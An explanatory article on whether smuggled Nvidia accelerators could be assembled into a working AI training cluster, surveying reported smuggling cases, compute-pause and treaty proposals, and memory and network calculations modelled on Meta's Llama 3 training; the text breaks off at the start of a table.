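# Could smuggled AI chips form a working training cluster, and how long would it last without resupply?

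## What a training cluster consists of, and why an isolated one matters

A training cluster is a set of computers that work together to produce one AI model. Its main component is the accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators in data centres come from the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts exports of the most capable accelerators to more than a dozen countries (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). Smugglers have evaded these restrictions, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that between 100,000 and 1 million of Nvidia's H100 accelerators have probably reached China this way. Whether smuggled chips can form a working cluster depends on what else their holder has, and how long the cluster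 lasts depends on what breaks and whether anyone can fix it.

### How many accelerators train one model

A large language model consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers over many steps. In each step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error in the model's predictions, and calculates how a small increase in each parameter would change that error. Together, these values form the gradient. The gradient points towards greater error, so the computer shifts all the parameters slightly in the opposite direction before starting the next step.

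Developers need many accelerators because training takes so much arithmetic. Scher and colleagues calculated that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed in 8-bit precision would perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. On the same optimistic assumptions, a thousand H100s would perform that many in about five weeks. Baker and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, reserve "large-scale" for the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, which is a reasonable threshold for a cluster that could matter internationally.

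The simplest way to divide the work is to give each accelerator its own copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Accelerator number *i* computes a gradient *gᵢ* from its share. The accelerators then average their gradients over the network, and each applies the same update:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × (*g₁* + *g₂* + … + *g_N*) / *N*

Here *w* is the set of parameters, *N* is the number of accelerators and *η* is the size of the adjustment. The averaging uses a lot of bandwidth, because every copy has to send and receive an amount of data comparable to the whole model at every step.

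A large model also doesn't fit on a single accelerator, which would have to store the parameters, their gradients, the running averages that the training software keeps for each parameter, and the intermediate results of the calculation. So engineers split the model as well. They may divide each layer's matrices across several accelerators, which then exchange partial results many times within a step, or they may assign successive layers to successive accelerators, which pass results down the line and back. Big training runs usually combine these methods.

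Nearly all such runs use synchronous training, in which every accelerator must finish a step before any starts the next, so the slowest one determines the speed of the run. If one drops out, the sum in the formula is missing a term. If that accelerator also held a slice of the model that no other had, the rest cannot complete the calculation. The software waits for a set time and then ends the job, even if all the other accelerators are healthy.

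The chance of a stoppage grows with the size of the cluster. If, for illustration, each accelerator stopped the job once every five years on average, 16 accelerators would stop it about every four months, and 10,000 would stop it every four to five hours.

### From the chip outward

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the processor, and its owner cannot add more. This is one reason raw speed is an incomplete measure of a stock of chips. The usual unit, the H100-equivalent, counts only peak arithmetic speed, so Scher and colleagues add a separate memory limit to their draft treaty, equal to the memory of 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread a forbidden run over many small sets of chips. Consumer hardware is a poor substitute for similar reasons. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues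 that hundreds of small chips cannot economically replace one H100, because delays between them and a shortage of memory waste much of their nominal speed.

Accelerators normally come in servers. A typical server holds eight, along with ordinary processors that feed them data. The accelerators share a board, power supplies and cooling, and communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's own fast link. Nvidia also sells rack-scale systems such as the GB300 NVL72, a cabinet in which 72 accelerators share one NVLink network.

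A network joins separate servers or cabinets into a cluster. It consists of network cards, switches, cables and, for longer distances, optical transceivers, which are plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light. Running a finished model, known as inference, needs little traffic between machines, because mostly short pieces of text go in and out. Training needs much more, because the machines must exchange gradients. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference for arms control. In one of its examples, inspectors leave fast links among 128 chips but restrict their outside connection, so that it has enough bandwidth for inference text but too little for training gradients.

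If that reasoning holds, someone with many chips and a poor network can run models but cannot train a large one. But Scher and Thiergart also warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. For this purpose, researchers have developed low-communication training, in which groups of accelerators work separately for long stretches and exchange updates only occasionally. Whether the cluster network is a bottleneck depends on how well this method works over slow links.

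The remaining parts, which are storage, power and cooling, are more ordinary. Storage holds the training data and the saved copies of the model. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare to the consumption of an average American home, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts, not counting the servers around them, the switches or the cooling plant. All of that power becomes heat, which the cooling plant has to remove continuously. A failed pump can idle more accelerators in an afternoon than chip faults do in a month, though a pump is much easier to replace than a chip.

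### Interruptions and permanent losses

Much of the confusion about how long AI hardware lasts comes from mixing up interruptions with permanent losses. An interruption is anything that stops a training job, such as a software crash, a loose cable, a memory error in an accelerator or a power dip. Operators can often restart the job on the same hardware. A permanent loss is a part that the holder cannot return to service with the means available. A fault that a manufacturer's repair centre would fix in a week may therefore be permanent for someone who cannot send the part in.

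Operators limit the damage from interruptions by saving checkpoints, copies of the run from which it can restart. A job that saves one every hour loses half an hour of work on average when it stops at a random moment, plus the time needed to find the fault and restart. Interruptions slow a run, but only permanent losses shrink the cluster. The useful measure of permanent losses is the annual loss rate, *r*, the expected number per accelerator per year. With *r* at 0.05, a holder of 10,000 accelerators would lose about 500 in the first year. Salvage, the use of working parts from broken servers to repair others, can keep the number of usable accelerators from falling as fast as the number of broken servers would suggest.

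AI chips can also become obsolete while they still work. Technology experts interviewed for CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimated that AI chips can be used to train large language models for 18 months to three years, and for lighter work for several years more. Such an estimate largely reflects competition, because a company retires a working chip when a better one makes it uneconomic. A holder who cannot buy the better chip does not have that reason to retire the old one. SpaceDaily carried a claim about breakdowns, an annual failure rate of 9 percent taken from a study by Meta of its Llama model, but the figure is of little use for assessing an isolated cluster unless we know whether it counts dead parts or interruptions.

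### Where the question comes from

The two-year horizon comes from Vitalik Buterin's *d/acc* (2025). Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had argued for "defensive accelerationism", the policy of speeding up technologies that protect people. Critics replied that this might work over half a century, but powerful AI could be three years away. In response, Buterin considered what regulation he would support in the worst case. His first choice was legal liability. He would go further only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. In that case, he would want a mechanism that could "reduce worldwide available compute by ~90-99% for 1-2 years" to give humanity more time to prepare at a critical moment.

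One option Buterin suggested was to build a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received new signatures each week from three international bodies, and nobody could authorise one machine without authorising all of them. He acknowledged that this was a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

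The plan deliberately leaves out between 1 and 10 percent of the world's compute. It also depends on new hardware, because accelerators built before the scheme would contain no trusted chip, and no one could add one to those that had already gone missing. The effectiveness of such a pause would therefore depend a good deal on what a hidden stock could accomplish in two years without new chips.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, propose a stricter and much longer halt, which could last for decades. Under their draft agreement of November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Within 120 days, each member would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored sites.

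In their notes on chip production, Scher and colleagues argue for tighter control of chip-making equipment than of chips because the life cycle of AI chips is "typically only a few years". This assumption needs testing. If it describes physical wear, a hidden stock would fail early in a long halt, and inspectors who missed some chips could wait for them to stop working. If it describes how soon companies replace chips when they can always buy newer ones, it doesn't show that hidden chips would fail soon. As a precaution, the draft counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, requires permission for salvage, and lets governments buy up broken chips so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored facility.

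*Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, 2026) summarises a third proposal, a scenario by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI. The forecasters estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. They assume that a cheating party secretly trains AI on the other 1.5 percent, and calculate that it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That estimate is one limit on how long the deal can safely run. Chip durability matters far more on this timescale than on Buterin's, because a chip that survives two years of hard use may well not survive ten.

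Export controls raise a milder version of the same problem. Even if enforcement became perfect tomorrow, the accelerators already across the border would stay there, so the value of the controls would depend partly on how long the owners could keep those chips running.

### Starting positions and holders

Smuggled chips can arrive in several forms, and the holder's prospects depend heavily on which. Loose accelerators are the worst starting point. They come with their HBM, but the holder still has to find suitable boards, host processors, power supplies and cooling. Some H100s are cards that fit an ordinary server slot, while others are modules that work only on a matching multi-accelerator board.

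A holder of complete servers is much better off. Each server works by itself, with NVLink connecting its eight accelerators, and can train a small model or fine-tune an existing one. But the holder still lacks the network needed to make a hundred servers work as one. Complete servers with their network are the best case. They are close to what a legal customer receives, and the holder has to arrange only the building, electricity and staff. A rack-scale system includes part of the network, but connecting several racks still takes switches and cables.

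Whether the operator starts with complete servers or loose accelerators affects how long the cluster lasts as well as how hard it is to assemble. Servers of the same type can be stripped for parts to repair one another, but machines built around loose accelerators may have mismatched boards that yield few usable spares.

In all three cases, the holder is cut off from new accelerators, spare parts and help from the vendor. How much this matters depends on who the holder is. Scher and Thiergart treat well-resourced states as the main threat to an agreement, with good reason. A state with an electronics industry can make or adapt cables, power supplies and cooling equipment, and perhaps switches and boards, and its engineers can diagnose faults without the vendor. Accelerators are harder to replace. According to Scher and colleagues, two or three companies dominate the production of HBM, and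 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. China is a partial exception, since it has an emerging domestic supply chain and produces some notable AI chips.

A small group without an industry behind it can't replace the chips it loses. It can buy a fan or a hard drive in a shop, but it probably can't repair a dead accelerator board. It is also likely to start with far fewer chips. In 2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, and few individuals own that many. Those 16 would need all of Buterin's two years to reach 10²⁴ operations even if none of them ever stopped, and losing one eight-chip server would halve the cluster.

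## Reported cases of smuggled AI hardware

Most of the reported cases involve complete servers. Others involve loose cards, usually in smaller quantities, and in November 2026 journalists found loan filings that list an entire rack-scale system in Shanghai. A holder of smuggled accelerators therefore probably starts with working machines or their parts rather than bare chips. The evidence ranges in strength from servers in customs custody and a guilty plea to claims by unnamed sources, and very little of it concerns the network that would join the servers into a cluster.

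### The size of the smuggled stock

The most detailed public estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI computing. Its median estimate of the compute smuggled into China through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate covers only hardware physically in China, not the foreign machines that Chinese companies rent.

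Epoch reached this figure by two methods. The first, on the export side, starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025 about diverted or missing chips. Leaving out attempts known to have failed, Epoch counted about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. The result depends most on the detection rate. Epoch's central guess is that about a quarter of diverted compute is detected, but it allowed for 10 to 80 percent, and the answer varies eightfold across that range. The median from this method is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

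The other method estimates sales by dealers in China, where reselling the chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who import without a dealer. This gives a median of about 700,000 chips. The two results agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent because both use several of the same cases. Epoch also combined them by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the final interval even if the evidence is no better.

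Two cases, one involving Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged total on the export side. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed and could not find about 50,000 of its chips. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed, the alleged total falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's final estimate would fall by less, because it already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Grunewald also cites a newer allegation that could raise the total. Two people told The Information, a technology news outlet, that Megaspeed's founder had helped arrange shipments of about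 240,000 banned chips into China, though some of these may be chips already counted in the Megaspeed case.

The estimate also doesn't show how the chips are grouped, which matters more for whether they could form a working cluster. Epoch AI listed the number and model of chips in each case, but not how many went to one buyer or whether switches and cables went with them. A stock of 660,000 H100-equivalents could be spread across a few dozen large data centres or thousands of server rooms. The sales journalists described were mostly small. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. The Wall Street Journal found many sellers with only dozens of chips.

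Counting in H100-equivalents also obscures the number of physical chips. Epoch's figures imply that one B200, an accelerator from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the median corresponds to about 466,000 physical accelerators. Accelerators fail individually, and each failed Blackwell chip removes more computing power than a failed H100.

### Loose cards and complete servers

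Chinese resale listings give a rough idea of how dealers package restricted chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) searched three online marketplaces and found 132 listings for these chips. Where sellers stated their stock, listings for servers averaged about 1,200 accelerators and listings for cards about 400. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and a dealer can easily advertise stock it doesn't have. They also cite a single customer's reported $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, which is 300 servers at eight chips each.

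Small purchases are also common. For *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. One institute bought four A100s, which are older than the H100. Four are useful for research or for running a trained AI model, but not enough to train a large one.

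One US prosecution involved both separate chips and complete computers. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which announced charges against four people in a Florida case, listed 400 A100s, 50 separate H200s, and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s.

The Supermicro case is much larger and involves complete servers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside contractor. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the manufacturer's servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least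 $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the servers held H200 and B200 accelerators. The H200 is similar to the H100 but has more memory.

Epoch counts about 80,000 chips in the $2.5 billion of servers. At eight accelerators per server, that is 10,000 servers at an average price of $250,000, so the $510 million batch would be about 2,000 servers with 16,000 accelerators. This estimate could be too high, since one FBI official spoke only of "hundreds of servers" and the mix of models in that batch may have been more expensive than average. But even 500 servers would hold 4,000 accelerators, enough to meet RAND's description of large-scale training if one customer had them all.

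It is far from certain that one customer received all the servers. The US Department of Justice describes several brokers with customers in China and discussions about the servers' various destinations. It mentions no switches, cables or optical transceivers. The omission is weak evidence that the buyers lacked them, because prosecutors had no need to list equipment bought elsewhere.

The charges are partly proven. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October. He pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads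 guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The manager was a fugitive when the charges became public, and prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself. Sun's plea is good evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China. The $2.5 billion is the value of what the intermediary bought, not of what crossed the border.

Other cases fit the same pattern on a smaller scale. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a second American prosecution in March 2026, over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 and another 30 in October, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The October servers were worth about 1.7 million ringgit each. The June servers were worth only about 0.7 million each, based on the total in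 The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), so the two shipments probably held different hardware. Officials said only that the October servers were bound for another Asian country. The Malaysian seizures are the firmest evidence of how smuggled chips are packaged, because customs has the machines. But the seized servers won't end up in a training cluster, and customs may be better at spotting pallets of servers than boxes of cards.

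Trade statistics can show signs of smuggling even when no one is caught. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and the category also includes ordinary servers. Still, the gap is large, and we would expect a gap in server trade if smugglers mostly moved complete machines.

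### A rack in Shanghai and a switch in Beijing

Until late 2026, there was little evidence that whole racks were being smuggled. A GB300 NVL72 weighs more than 1.5 tonnes, and people who described the trade to reporters said buyers preferred smaller machines. Bloomberg then found one of these racks in Chinese loan documents. According to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026), a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The documents listed the rack's serial number and its location, a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed's founder. Bloomberg's reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack.

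Three days later, Gigabyte replied that the rack was a sample it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 under the required export licence, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Gigabyte has not published the licence or named the customer, and nobody has explained how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed shipped equipment to the site. A borrower could in principle list collateral that doesn't exist, but Gigabyte accepts that the serial number belongs to a real machine. The documents don't show who broke the law, if anyone did. Sending Blackwell chips to China has always required an American licence, and no such licence is known for this rack.

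A single rack with 72 accelerators, if each is equivalent to a B200, amounts to about 180 H100-equivalents, more than eleven times the limit above which MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring. The rack could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over two months without external network switches, on the same optimistic assumptions under which 16 H100s would take two years.

Stan reports that a second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips at the same site as the rack when it took out a loan in 2025. If the H200 servers are the usual eight-accelerator type, they hold 256 accelerators. The account of the filings doesn't mention a cluster network to connect them.

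The best document on network equipment is a contract, examined by C4ADS, for a medical AI platform at Peking University's health science centre. It included an Nvidia Quantum-2 QM9700, a switch for fast links between servers, in the same lot as a Dell storage unit and a Huawei server. C4ADS notes that such networking hardware is subject to American export controls. The contract shows that a Chinese institution found a supplier willing to sell it a restricted switch, though it doesn't prove that the switch was delivered. It also covers only one lot for a hospital, whereas a cluster of several thousand accelerators needs many switches. Other companies also make switches, however, so a buyer who couldn't get this model would have alternatives.

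### The chips in China Telecom's network

In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security firm, said it had identified 32 B300 accelerators, a later Blackwell model, inside the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava could not determine where the chips physically were. They would fill four ordinary servers, but they could also be part of a larger installation that Lava could only partly see, and they may belong to a customer to whom China Telecom only provides an internet connection. One company's technical observation is better evidence than rumour, but it does not show how the chips were packaged or used.

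Nvidia replied that chip smuggling is "a drop in the bucket" and remains a non-factor. This can be reconciled with Epoch's estimate, because three percent of the world's AI compute is small beside Nvidia's total sales, even though it would be about a third of what China has.

### Whether smuggled chips have trained a leading model

DeepSeek is the most important case here because its models are among China's best. In December 2025 The Information, in *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*, cited six people with knowledge of the matter who said the company was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. The servers had supposedly entered China in pieces. The Decoder adds that dealers allegedly reassembled them at Chinese facilities, and that the operation relied on eight-accelerator servers because they are easier to move and maintain.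 If that is right, the parts came from matching machines, so the buyers would not have had to find compatible boards.

Nvidia disputed the story, telling Tom's Hardware that it had seen no evidence that data centres were built to deceive it, then dismantled and rebuilt elsewhere. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it would pursue any tip. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment, according to DigiTimes.

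Two months later a senior Trump administration official made a similar allegation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Nvidia declined to comment this time, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Used Nvidia's Blackwell Chips to Train AI Models Says US Official* (2026).

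The first published technical evidence followed in November 2026, in Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, from Unemployment Labs. Training begins from random numbers, which software generates from a seed. Their arrangement depends on how many processor cores the chip has, and faint traces of them survive in the finished model. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for the ones that reproduced those traces. In a search that large, chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 standard deviations, but the best matches for six recent Chinese models ranged from 49 to 1,385. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

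Both versions of DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, match Blackwell chips, whereas DeepSeek-V3 matches the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Unemployment Labs estimates from the size of the models and their training data that the larger version, V4-Pro, needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell accelerators for two to three months, though anything from 750 to 6,000 is possible. That agrees with the "several thousand" in the original allegation, and a smuggler could realistically supply that many. DeepSeek disclosed that it used 2,048 accelerators for V3, fewer than the 2,400 in the single order that Grunewald and Fist described.

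The evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips is strong, but the evidence for everything else is weaker. The fingerprint identifies only the chip that generated the starting numbers, though it is natural to infer that the same kind of chip did the training. The claim that the chips were in Inner Mongolia comes from one unnamed official, and the claim that they were smuggled comes from six unnamed people. The fingerprint would look the same if DeepSeek had rented the chips in another country. Grunewald explains that this is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company has its headquarters in China.

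V4-Pro does not fit the smuggling story well. It matches the GB200 or GB300, the Blackwell variants in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, but The Information's sources reportedly said that smugglers and their clients preferred eight-accelerator servers. Only the smaller version, V4-Flash, matches the B200 or B300 chips in those servers. DeepSeek may have trained the smaller model on smuggled servers and the larger one on rented racks, or racks may reach China more often than those sources thought. The rack in Shanghai makes the second explanation somewhat more plausible than it was a year ago.

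The same uncertainty applies to Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, whose Kimi K3 also matches the GB200 or GB300. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the American government's claim that Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. Chinese financing filings point to a third arrangement, in which Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

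## How much memory, network and power a training run needs: calculations

Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3 405B is a good comparison for a smuggled cluster because Meta published the details and used H100s in eight-accelerator servers, the machines that appear most often in smuggling cases. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 accelerators, which fill 2,048 servers. A cluster of 1,024 accelerators in 128 servers is closer to the orders that dealers have described. It is a sixteenth the size of Meta's but needs far less than a sixteenth of the network equipment.

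Meta ran about 16.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model at each step. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to process the text and four to calculate the gradient. One step therefore takes

6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Each accelerator sustained 400 trillion operations per second, about 40 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), Meta's account of how it divided the work, also uses that peak. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion, but that applies only when the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, which ordinary training doesn't allow.

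At Meta's speed, 16,384 accelerators finish a step in 6.2 seconds and the whole run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 67 days, if nothing interrupts them. The smaller cluster needs about 100 seconds for the same step and almost three years for the run. It would not finish within Buterin's two-year window, but in that time it could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about eight times the number used to train DeepSeek-V3.

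### Fitting the model into memory

A parameter takes up only 2 bytes in 16-bit precision, but training it takes about 16. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a widely used way of dividing this data among accelerators, counts 2 bytes for the parameter, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser, the part of the software that decides how far to adjust each parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks down the 12 bytes into a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter (4 bytes) and two running averages (8 bytes). For Llama 3 405B this gives

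405 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 6.5 terabytes,

which would fill 81 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Meta kept its gradients in 32-bit precision, which raises the total to 7.3 terabytes and the minimum to 92 accelerators.

Neither figure includes activations, the intermediate results that the software must keep until it has calculated the gradient. For a single sequence of 8,192 tokens, the output of one layer takes up 268 megabytes. The software normally keeps several results of about that size from each of the model's 126 layers.

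Adding HBM to a finished chip is impossible because the manufacturer joins the memory to the processor with thousands of microscopic connections before sealing the package. Those short, dense connections also make HBM fast. Nvidia states that the H100 can read its own memory at 3.35 terabytes per second. It reaches the server's ordinary memory over PCIe, the standard connection for add-on cards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives PCIe's speed as 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, which is about fifty times slower.

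Meta fitted the model in memory by spreading each copy over 128 accelerators. Each accelerator then held about 3.2 billion parameters, which would take up 51 of its 80 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. Meta trained 128 copies of the model and divided the optimiser data among them, which reduced the total to 13 to 19 gigabytes per accelerator, depending on the precision of the gradients. The rest was free for activations. A 1,024-accelerator cluster would have only eight copies to share the optimiser data, but would still need just 17 to 24 gigabytes per accelerator.

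Someone with fewer accelerators, or less memory in each, can save memory by training more slowly. One way is to discard most activations and recompute them when calculating gradients. This typically reduces training speed by about a third, according to *SuperOffload* (2025). The slowdown was smaller for Meta. Training a scaled-down version of Llama 3 became 17.5 percent faster when Chu and colleagues balanced memory use well enough to stop recomputing.

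Another method is to move data into ordinary memory. This works well for optimiser data, which the accelerator needs only once per step. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that this freed 15 to 20 gigabytes per accelerator when training DeepSeek-V3, while adding only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per step, and that the technique is most effective on machines with fast connections. On an H100, moving 20 gigabytes out and back over PCIe would take about 0.6 seconds, which is tolerable in a six-second step.

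Activations are harder to move because the accelerator produces them continuously. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports trying this in Olmo-core, a program for training language models, and giving up because the accelerators produced activations about six times faster than PCIe could carry them away. A faster connection would not have been enough, because eight accelerators together would have sent about 3 terabytes per second into the server's ordinary memory, more than it could absorb.

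The extreme case is *MegaTrain* (2026), a system that trains models with more than 100 billion parameters on a single accelerator. It keeps everything in ordinary memory and streams the model through the accelerator one layer at a time. Nvidia's eight-accelerator DGX H100 server has 2 terabytes of ordinary memory, enough for about 125 billion parameters, so four of these servers could hold Llama 3 405B. But their 32 H100s would need 94 years to train it even at Meta's speed per accelerator, which streaming would probably not match. For a holder with only a few servers, time is therefore a much tighter limit than memory.

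For larger holders, limited memory mainly increases the load on the network. When less of the model fits on each accelerator, engineers have to split it into more pieces, which then exchange more data. In small-scale tests on about 2,000 accelerators, Chu and colleagues found that splitting each layer four ways instead of eight made training roughly 10 percent faster, but the four-way split needs more memory per accelerator.

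Many recent models need even more memory for the amount of arithmetic they do. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needs 10.7 terabytes, about two-thirds more than Llama 3 405B, even though each token takes less than a tenth of the arithmetic. Developers can reduce the 16 bytes with lower-precision formats, but a holder whose accelerators are short of memory gains less from a mixture-of-experts design than the low arithmetic count suggests.

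### What the accelerators send one another

Engineers can divide the work through data parallelism (separate copies of the model), tensor parallelism (split matrices within each layer) and pipeline parallelism (successive layers on successive accelerators). Meta combined all three. It split each layer across the eight accelerators of one server and divided the layers among 16 servers, so each copy of the model used 128 accelerators. It ran 128 copies in parallel. For very long texts, it also divided each sequence among accelerators, but most of the training did not use this.

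NVLink and network speeds are quoted differently. Nvidia's 900 gigabytes per second for NVLink is the sum of both directions, so an H100 can send 450. Network engineers count bits rather than bytes, and in one direction only. The 400-gigabit link that Meta gave each accelerator therefore carries 50 gigabytes per second, a ninth of NVLink's one-way speed.

Data parallelism requires the copies to average their gradients once per step. In the usual method the accelerators form a ring, and each one sends

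2 × (*N* − 1)/*N* × (size of the gradient),

where *N* is the number of copies. Each of Meta's accelerators held 3.2 billion parameters, so its 16-bit gradient was 6.3 gigabytes, and with 128 copies it would send 12.6 gigabytes per step. Meta's real traffic was about half as much again, because it sent the gradients in 32-bit precision and the updated parameters in 16-bit.

Pipeline parallelism, in its simplest form, sends much less. Each stage passes the output of its last layer to the next stage, and a signal of the same size comes back during the gradient calculation. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains how the eight accelerators in a server can each send an eighth of this output. For Llama 3 405B, each accelerator's share is 34 megabytes per sequence in each direction. Each copy of the model processed 16 sequences per step,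 so the total per accelerator is 1.1 gigabytes per step, counting both directions.

The drawback of a pipeline is that the last stage is idle until the first sequence reaches it, and the first stage is idle at the end. With *p* stages and *m* sequences, the idle time is (*p* − 1)/*m* of the working time, which for Meta's 16 stages and 16 sequences would be 94 percent. Meta reduced this by giving each accelerator several short runs of layers from different parts of the model instead of one long run. With *v* runs per accelerator, the idle time falls by a factor of *v*, but the traffic rises by the same factor. Chu and colleagues measured idle time of 12 percent, which fits *v* = 8 and implies traffic of about 8.6 gigabytes per step.

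Tensor parallelism needs by far the most traffic. When several accelerators share a layer, each calculates only part of the result, so they must add up the parts before continuing. They do this four times per layer for every sequence, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. The formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* implies that each accelerator in Meta's run sent about 237 gigabytes per step.

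Dividing these amounts by the speed of each connection gives the minimum time the traffic takes in each step. The whole step takes the 16,384 accelerators about 6 seconds.

| Traffic per accelerator per step | NVLink | PCIe | 400 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
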